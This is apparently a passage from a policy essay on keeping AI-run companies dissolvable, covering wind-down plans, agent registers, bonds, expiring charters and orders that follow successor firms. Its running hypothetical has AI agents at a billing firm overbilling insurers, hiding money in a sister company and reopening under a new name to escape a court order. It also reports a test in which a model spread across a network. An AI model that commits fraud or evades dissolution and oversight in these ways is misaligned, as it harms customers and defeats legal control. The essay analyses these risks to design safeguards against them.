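British rules put more of the planning on the supplier. Under the FCA's *CTPS 4.9 Requirement 8*, a supplier must be ready to end a critical service in an orderly way, transfer the service to someone else where possible, and return customers' assets. Bank of England guidance (2024) explains that the supplier has to prepare before any insolvency, and that the service might end because of a court ruling or enforcement action. The rule therefore covers a supplier that officials shut down for misconduct as well as one that runs out of money.

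The British rules have two gaps that matter for AI-run firms. They don't set detailed capital requirements, so a supplier could have an excellent plan but no money to carry it out. They also don't require the supplier to hand over its technology beyond what an orderly exit needs, which could lead to long arguments about what that includes. The supplier must, however, give regulators a named contact who is an employee or a member of its governing body, and the billing firm has nobody who could fill that role.

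Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic, although banks can use Anthropic's models through some of the cloud companies on both lists. No designated supplier has failed, so the exit plans remain unproven. These rules protect the financial industry, so they would not help 300 American hospitals.

### A plan for the billing firm

A state could still borrow from them. The hospitals would need six months to move to rivals, and a hospital might have only enough cash for 40 days. A wind-down plan has to shorten the move or keep the bills going out in the meantime, and preferably both.

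**Portable data.** Every night the firm would copy its records for each hospital to storage that the hospital controls, in a format that rival suppliers had agreed on. The copy has to include unfinished work, such as which claims an insurer has refused and the deadlines for contesting them. Insurers can reject late claims, so a hospital that lost track of a month's deadlines could permanently lose some of the money from those claims.

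Each hospital would keep a tested substitute by sending perhaps 2% of its claims, worth $2 million a year, through a second supplier all the time. This would cost more than using one supplier, but the second supplier would already be connected to the hospital's records, and setting up that connection is probably the slowest part of a move. If the five rivals could then each take 20 hospitals a month instead of ten, the move would take three months. The substitute should also use a model from a different developer. Otherwise one faulty model, or one government order like the one that shut off Anthropic's models in June, could stop both suppliers.

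A neutral company would hold in escrow a copy of the billing firm's software, its agents' instructions and the passwords for insurers' systems, and release them to an administrator on a court's order. The firm can't deposit a model that it rents, so its contracts with the developer and the cloud provider would have to let an administrator keep using their services.

**Prepaid money.** Suppose it costs $5 million a month to serve all 300 hospitals, and 50 leave each month. If costs fall in step with the number of hospitals, the six-month wind-down will cost $17.5 million. If costs don't fall at all, it will cost $30 million. The firm has $20 million in the bank, and the insurers it cheated will want that money. The wind-down money should therefore sit in a separate trust that other creditors can't reach. The firm could add to the trust each time it signs up a hospital, so the fund grows with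 the number of customers.

An administrator, like Bulb's, would have a legal duty to the customers and would take control of the accounts, passwords and contracts. In a fraud case, the administrator also needs a way to send honest bills.

All five together would make the attorney general much more willing to sue. Data and escrow are cheap and would help with any kind of failure, so legislators could reasonably require them of every AI-run firm with essential customers. The substitute and the trust cost more and make sense only once a firm serves many customers who can't easily leave. In either case, outsiders need to test the plan, because an AI agent can write a convincing one in minutes and regulators may simply accept it, as Washington Mutual's regulators spent years accepting its managers' promises to improve.

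### When no human understands the work

Parts of the banking model would not work here. Bail-in is useless because the billing firm has almost no bonds to turn into shares. The FDIC has its own trained staff and a fund that banks pay into, but no official body is prepared to run a billing company. Deposits are also easier to move than billing work, because a bank that takes over an account mainly needs to know whose it is and how much is in it, while a supplier that takes over billing has to know how to do the work.

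The biggest difference between these cases and the billing firm is the staff. Silicon Valley Bank's bridge bank could pay employees to stay, and Bulb's administrators took over a working company whose people knew its systems. Even if every Bulb employee had quit, gas and electricity would have kept arriving through other companies' pipes and wires. The billing firm's agents do all of its work. They may have learned from millions of claims how each insurer handles claims for each kind of treatment, and no human may have written that down.

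Keeping the agents that sent the false bills might be acceptable for a few weeks if the only fault was a bad instruction, because the administrator could correct it. It would be reckless if nobody knew why they had overcharged.

The administrator could instead offer a cruder service. Suppose routine claims bring in 80% of each hospital's money. Another developer's model could send the routine claims and leave the difficult ones for later, with human billing clerks checking samples of its work. The hospitals would be short of cash but could probably pay their staff.

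Officials could test beforehand whether this would work by having an outside team run ten hospitals' billing for a fortnight each year, using only the material in escrow and none of the firm's agents. Officials would choose the hospitals at random so that the firm could not prepare easy ones. If the ten hospitals' accepted claims fell by more than an agreed amount, the firm could take no new customers until it passed the test. An agent could write the outside team's manual, which the exercise would also test.

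An AI may find better methods that people can't follow, and requiring every method to be simple enough for humans would mean giving them up. The exercise avoids most of that problem because the fallback only has to be good enough to keep hospitals open. But some services may have no crude version. A firm whose agents continuously balance an electricity grid could fail every exercise, and regulators should find that out before the grid depends on the firm.

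Cash advances can keep hospitals running for a while even when nobody can do their billing. After the cyberattack on Change Healthcare in 2024, Medicare advanced money to hospitals based on their past claims. One month's income for all 300 of the billing firm's hospitals would be about $2.5 billion, but insurers already owe most of that for treatment the hospitals have provided, and would subtract the advances from later payments. For a profitable hospital waiting to be paid, an advance may be more useful than any escrow agreement.

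### Resolution for AI companies

No government seems to have proposed a resolution regime designed for AI companies. The House resolution from Casar and Waters would leave insolvent AI companies to ordinary bankruptcy. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) lists its other aims, including direct aid to households, protection for retirement savings and disclosure of the industry's debts. None of these would keep an AI service running. The resolution is mainly concerned with who loses money, as is Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, which argues that other policies could deal with the damage from an AI crash better than a bailout.

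Ordinary bankruptcy may be enough for a developer whose customers pay more than it costs to run its existing models. A court could let the developer stop training new models, which is very expensive, and keep serving the old ones while it looked for a buyer. But bankruptcy exists mainly for creditors. If they would get more by selling the computers immediately, a hospital that relies on the model has little power to stop them. Special administration like Bulb's would give customers an administrator whose job is to protect them.

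A regime for developers would have problems that Bulb's administrators never faced. Whoever ran a bridge company would control its models' weights, including any the developer had judged too dangerous to release, and would need security as good as the developer's. The most capable buyer would probably be a rival, so a sale could leave an AI company that was even harder to close, as happened when UBS bought Credit Suisse.

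Bank resolution and special administration normally begin when a firm is failing or can't pay its debts. But a court could dissolve a profitable AI developer that had done enough harm. A law for that case would have to let the court appoint an administrator when it orders dissolution. It would also have to require the developer to file and test its wind-down plan while the company is still healthy.

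## Legal conditions that keep an AI-run firm dissolvable

A tested wind-down plan would let an attorney general close the billing firm without bankrupting the hospitals it serves. Someone would still have to find out who runs the firm, be willing to sue it, and stop its agents from reopening it under another name. Lawmakers have faced similar problems with banks, oil wells and bus companies.

### A human who can stop the firm

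Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre want the law to require every company to have at least one identifiable person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. The rule would apply to companies that do business in a place as well as those chartered there. It would outlaw LLCs without members and pairs of LLCs that own only each other, and it would restore the threat of prison. Because the rule would cover all companies, officials would not first have to prove that a firm was AI-run. Proving it would be hard at the bakery, where the sisters still approve every proposal with a click.

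In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee draws on the law on managers' duties to argue, similarly, that nothing should operate a business if the law can't hold it to account.

Courts and regulators already punish managers for failures they did not personally cause. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in one of its warehouses. He was guilty because he had the authority to fix the problem and had failed to, whether or not he meant any harm. Since 2016, British banks have had to name the senior manager responsible for each area of their business. After a botched computer upgrade in 2018 locked customers of one bank, TSB, out of their accounts, regulators fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready. Many failures at AI-run firms would probably also come from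 someone trusting a system without checking it.

The main weakness of requiring an accountable human is that people will lend their names for money. In the late 1990s the residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 people, held an estimated 15,000 company directorships. An English court gave one islander, a director of more than 1,300 companies, a 12-year ban from running companies. Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human.

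A legislature could limit how many firms one person may be responsible for. Officials could also visit firms at random and test whether the named person has control by asking them to stop all outgoing payments for an hour. A stand-in without the passwords would fail. Someone who had the passwords but always followed the agent's suggestions would pass, but that person could at least obey a court order, and would have a reason to if the penalty for refusing was prison.

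The responsibility also has to last beyond the company's formation. In the most autonomous form under Argentina's bill, a human promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, according to Stanciuc. The promoter therefore has little reason to watch what the company does three years later.

### A register of agents

Making a human accountable does little if nobody can trace an agent's actions to that person's firm. Hoel and Aguirre propose a national registry that would give each agent an ID, like a license plate, and link the agent to a human supervisor.

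Arbel and colleagues describe a possible register for the human-owned companies they propose. Each company's entry would list its owners and a public key, which is a published code that matches a secret one. An agent would sign each order with the secret code, and the other party's computer would check the signature against the register in less than a second. The entry could also limit what the agent may do, for example by capping its deals at $10,000 or ending its authority on a set date.

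Such a register would make dissolution much more effective. If a court cancelled the billing firm's entry, insurers' computers would reject its agents' next claims, even if no official had found the agents.

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach 2026) proposes attracting firms to a register by offering them legal protections. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary registration would leave too many gaps, because some people never choose to deal with an AI, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, and others, such as money launderers, would rather not know who they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would require registration for significant transactions, and they suggest making businesses that fail to check an agent's credentials jointly liable for the harm it causes.

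In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) recommends registering and identifying autonomous agents. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government's standards institute identify technical standards for authenticating agents online, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

A register can't stop software that never registers. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a test by Anthropic in which a freely available model spread to all eight computers on a network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the break-ins trivially easy. Registered businesses would refuse to deal with such copies, but the copies could keep running on computers they had broken into. The paper therefore recommends starting registration before unregistered agents become common.

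False entries are a more ordinary problem. For most of its history, Britain's company register accepted almost anything people submitted, and identity checks for new directors became compulsory only in November 2025.

### Charters that expire

Expiring charters, like those of early American banks, require the company to seek renewal instead of requiring officials to revoke the charter. An AI-run firm might receive a five-year charter and have to show at renewal that it had an accountable human, enough money to pay for harm, and a working wind-down plan. Officials rarely use their power to revoke charters, but under this rule the firm would end even if they did nothing.

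Few modern companies have expiring charters, so the best evidence comes from public bodies. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923, or 85%, still existed in 1973. His book, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), is the usual source for the claim that agencies almost never disappear. But comparing two dates misses every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, including many from the New Deal and the Second World War.

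David Lewis (2002) found that 62% of agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. Agencies were more likely to end when their political opponents came to power. Some of the difference between the studies' results comes from what each scholar counted as an ending, since an agency's work can continue inside another agency. Even so, Lewis's method is better for judging how long a new organization will last, because it follows each agency from its creation.

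State sunset laws are a more direct test of expiry, because they end an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it, usually after a review. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. Several later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and mostly closed small boards. Texas has kept its system and, in several hundred reviews, has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred about 50 more.

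Important organizations usually survive. The Export-Import Bank finances foreign purchases of American goods. When Congress let its charter lapse in 2015, the bank could manage its old loans but not make new ones. Boeing and other exporters lobbied for the bank, and Congress renewed the charter five months later. The hospitals that use the billing firm would also lobby to keep it.

Expiry would therefore dissolve abandoned and minor firms but rarely an essential one. It would mainly serve as a regular date for checking the other safeguards. Officials should decide whether to renew the charter at least a year before it ends, since the hospitals would need up to six months to move.

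Delaware could afford the checks. If it had a million AI-run firms on five-year charters, it would have to review 200,000 a year. At two hours each, the reviews would take about 220 full-time staff, who would cost little compared with $300 million in annual fees. Two hours would be far too short to review the billing firm, so most of the staff's time should go to firms with many dependent customers.

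### A bond large enough to matter

The billing firm's $10 million fraud has a 20% chance of detection, so only the risk of losing more than $50 million would deter it. The firm has $20 million and can move most of that to a sister company. A bond would put the money where a court could reach it.

The firm can't post $50 million of its own, but it could buy a surety bond. A surety company promises to pay the victims and can then claim the money back from the firm. At a typical price of 1% to 3%, the bond would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million a year, compared with the firm's spending of about $60 million a year to serve its hospitals.

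The victims would then be safe, but the fraud might still pay. The surety could recover at most $20 million from the firm, so the firm's expected loss would still be $4 million. The surety, however, would have $30 million of its own money at risk and therefore a reason to inspect the firm's claims. If its inspections raised the chance of detection above 50%, the firm's expected loss would exceed $10 million and the fraud would no longer be worthwhile. A surety might also demand collateral, or a human guarantor who could be held accountable.

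Compulsory insurance works better for accidents than for fraud. An insurer normally can't reclaim a payment from its own customer, and many states forbid insurance against deliberate wrongdoing. Werbach's highest tier of registration requires a surety bond, and he expects the information in the register to help insurers cover AI agents.

Oil companies' bonds for wells on federal land have fallen far short of cleanup costs. From 1960, companies had to post at least $10,000 per lease. By 2018 their bonds averaged about $2,100 per well, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, while even an inexpensive cleanup cost about $20,000. The government did not raise the minimum until 2024. An AI-run firm's bond should therefore rise automatically with the amount of money it handles. If a firm with 30 hospitals could steal a tenth as much as one with 300, it would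 need a bond of about $5 million.

### What California's AB 316 does

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her statement *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Under the same section, defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

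Suppose an insurer sues the billing firm and wins $30 million. The firm could not blame its agents, but it could pay only $20 million. The insurer might then push it into bankruptcy, which would leave a company with no assets on the register and the agents free to work for another firm. The section gives a judge no power to dissolve the company or stop the agents.

AB 316 could still help someone who wanted to dissolve the firm. A judgment would give an attorney general evidence of misconduct that a court had already examined. The law also covers people who developed or modified the AI, so a founder who built the agents could be a defendant even after resigning.

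### Orders that follow the business

In June 2008 federal regulators ordered Angel Tours, a Texas bus company, to stop operating. Its owner carried on under another name, Iguala BusMex, and that August one of the company's buses crashed near Sherman, Texas, killing 17 people. The GAO later counted 1,136 trucking and bus companies that registered in 2010 and showed signs of being old companies under new names. Among the new companies it studied, 18% of those with such signs later had severe crashes, compared with 6% of the others.

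Some companies that were ordered off the road reopened as new companies to avoid the order. Regulators responded by comparing the owners, addresses, vehicles and staff of new companies with those of old ones. If a new company is really an old one trying to avoid an order, regulators can now order it off the road too. The law needs a similar rule for successors to AI-run firms.

Ordinary company law only partly keeps an AI-run firm dissolvable. A company that buys another's assets usually doesn't take on its debts. Courts make exceptions for fraud and for a buyer that is a "mere continuation" of the seller, but to find continuation they usually look for the same owners or directors in both companies. The billing firm has no human owners, so a second pair of LLCs would look unrelated to the first.

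To decide whether a new AI-run company is a continuation of an old one, a court could check whether it uses the old company's instructions and stored records and serves the same customers. Using the same model would be weak evidence, because thousands of unrelated businesses may use it. An agent could rewrite its instructions in minutes to hide the connection, but it would struggle to hide that the new company serves the same customers, such as 300 hospitals.

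Federal injunctions already bind people and companies that knowingly help a defendant disobey, so a sister company that knew about an order could not lawfully carry on the banned business for the billing firm. A dissolution order should also cover any company that created the firm and profited from it. Otherwise that company could shift all the blame onto a disposable company like the one *Human Indignity* describes.

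The rule needs an exception for honest buyers. No rival would take over the billing firm's hospitals if it also inherited the firm's fraud debts. A court supervising the wind-down could approve the transfer and free the buyer from those debts, as bankruptcy courts often do.

### Bank accounts and computers

A firm that copies itself faster than a court can hold hearings still needs money and computers to run on. A judge could order banks to freeze its accounts and cloud companies to stop running its agents. Even without such an order, Arbel and colleagues expect cloud companies to prefer registered customers, because a court would enforce contracts with them.

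The legislature should explicitly give courts the power to freeze an AI-run firm's assets before judgment. In 1999 the US Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't do this to a defendant in an ordinary claim for money. English judges can, if there is a real risk that the defendant will hide the assets.

Freezing all of the firm's payments would hurt the hospitals, which collect about $82 million a day through it. The order should block the firm's own spending and any transfer to a new recipient, allow payments to hospitals, and hand the computers to an administrator.

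Officials could misuse the same power. From 2013 the US Department of Justice investigated banks that served payday lenders and other industries it considered risky, in a program called Operation Choke Point. Lawful businesses complained that they had lost their accounts without a hearing, and the department ended the program in 2017. Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, compares the program to proposals to make payment and computing companies liable for dealing with unregistered agents. The comparison is fair if officials can pressure those companies informally, but much weaker if the companies have to act only on a judge's order against a named firm.

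Some software is also beyond the reach of these orders. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its programs kept running on a public blockchain, and in 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction programs that nobody owned or could change. An AI-run firm that dealt only in cryptocurrency might escape such orders in the same way, but one that served hospitals could not.

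### Firms chartered elsewhere

California can set conditions for selling to its hospitals, even for companies it can't dissolve because they are chartered in Delaware or the Marshall Islands. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law under which out-of-state companies that register to do business there must accept lawsuits in its courts, even over events elsewhere. A state could similarly require an AI-run firm to name an accountable human and post a bond before it served local customers. A firm that refused would still have its charter, but it couldn't do business with those customers.

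LoPucki expects competition between states to defeat any rule on who may control a company. The argument is strong for rules imposed through a company's charter, because a firm can get another charter cheaply. It is weaker for rules on selling to a state's customers, because a hospital in Fresno can't move to Wyoming. But the US Constitution limits how far a state may burden interstate trade, and a small state might hesitate to drive away a supplier its hospitals needed. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre leave open how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another. Congress could avoid much of the difficulty within the United States by setting national conditions.

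For foreign firms, Hoel and Aguirre suggest using the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its standards already call for banks to check the identity of companies. If a bank can't find anyone who owns or controls a company, it may instead record a senior manager, who could be a stand-in. An updated standard could require banks to refuse a company unless a human could show real control over it.

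FATF can't fine anyone, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being listed reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The Marshall Islands would have to take that threat seriously, but the United States has less to fear. FATF raised the US rating for company transparency in 2024 because of a new ownership-reporting law, and a year later the Treasury exempted American companies from that law.

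### Who pays the officials

The Office of Thrift Supervision was slow to close a bank that paid up to 15% of the agency's budget. To avoid such capture, fees from AI-run firms should go into general public funds, and the office that can seek dissolution should receive a fixed budget for several years at a time. Funding that office with a share of the assets it seized would be a bad substitute, because the office would then profit from closing firms that had done little wrong.

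Public funding is vulnerable too, because companies can lobby to cut it. Between 2010 and 2018, Congress cut the Internal Revenue Service's budget by about a fifth after inflation, and the share of individual tax returns the agency audited fell by almost half.

Letting other people sue would make dissolution cases less dependent on any one office. The campaign group Free Speech For People (2015) has drafted a model law that would let citizens and shareholders ask a court to revoke a charter if they alleged three different corporate felonies within ten years. Under such a law, a judge might have examined the evidence against Unocal that California's attorney general rejected within days. But a competitor could easily make allegations to frighten a firm's customers. Requiring convictions, or a judge's permission before the case proceeds, would reduce that risk.

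### Notice, hearings and appeals

An official who wanted to silence an organization could abuse any of these powers. The order that kept the NAACP out of Alabama for eight years began as a temporary one, issued before the group could defend itself.

A firm would normally get written notice of the accusations and time to answer them, but an AI-run firm's agents could use that time to empty its accounts. Bank regulators face a similar problem, and in 1947 the US Supreme Court allowed them to seize a savings association first and hold the hearing afterwards. A court could freeze an AI-run firm's assets without warning and hold a hearing soon afterwards. In federal courts, temporary orders made without notice already expire within 14 days, unless the court extends them once for the same length or the other side agrees to a longer extension.

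A court should dissolve the firm only after a full hearing. The attorney general should have to prove serious or repeated harm, not just missing paperwork, and the judge should consider narrower remedies, such as replacing the agents. The firm should be able to appeal before anyone sells its assets or deletes its records, while an administrator keeps the service running. Requiring an accountable human is meant to restrain the firm, but it would also help the firm defend itself, because that person could receive the notice and hire a lawyer.

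The power to refuse to renew a charter needs similar safeguards. In 2017 Texas's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill that would have renewed several agencies, including the state medical board, to force a special session on unrelated legislation. The legislature renewed the board that summer. An AI-run firm that met published conditions should have a right to renewal, and a judge should be able to review a refusal.

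Most of these safeguards make it easier to start a case or to stop a successor. The billing firm's best protection is the harm its customers would suffer if it were dissolved. The safeguards do less to reduce that harm, so they need to be combined with a tested wind-down plan.

| Safeguard | Does anyone hold the power to dissolve it? | Would they use it? | What would outsiders lose? | Would the activity stop? |
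|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable human | Someone inside the firm can close it | Prison is a reason to obey a court | Little effect | That person can switch off the agents |
| Register of agents | Officials can find the firm and its owners | Evidence is easier to collect | Little effect | Honest businesses refuse its agents |
| Expiring charter | The firm ends unless officials renew it | Doing nothing no longer protects the firm | Less, if the decision comes a year early | Only if a successor can't get a charter |
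| Bond or insurance | Little effect | A surety has a reason to report misconduct | Victims receive compensation | Little effect |
| Orders reaching successors and sister companies | The court's power covers related companies | A case is more worthwhile | Less, if honest buyers are exempt | Yes, if the court can recognize the successor |
| Control of accounts and computing | A judge can act without the firm's help | A case is quicker | More, unless hospital payments continue | Yes, for firms that use banks and rented computers |
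| Independent funding | Little effect | Officials lose no income by acting | Little effect | Little effect |
| Court review and appeal | The power has clear limits | Political cases become harder | Less, if service continues during an appeal | Little effect |
| Tested wind-down plan | Little effect | Officials have less harm to fear | Much less | The service continues under another firm |
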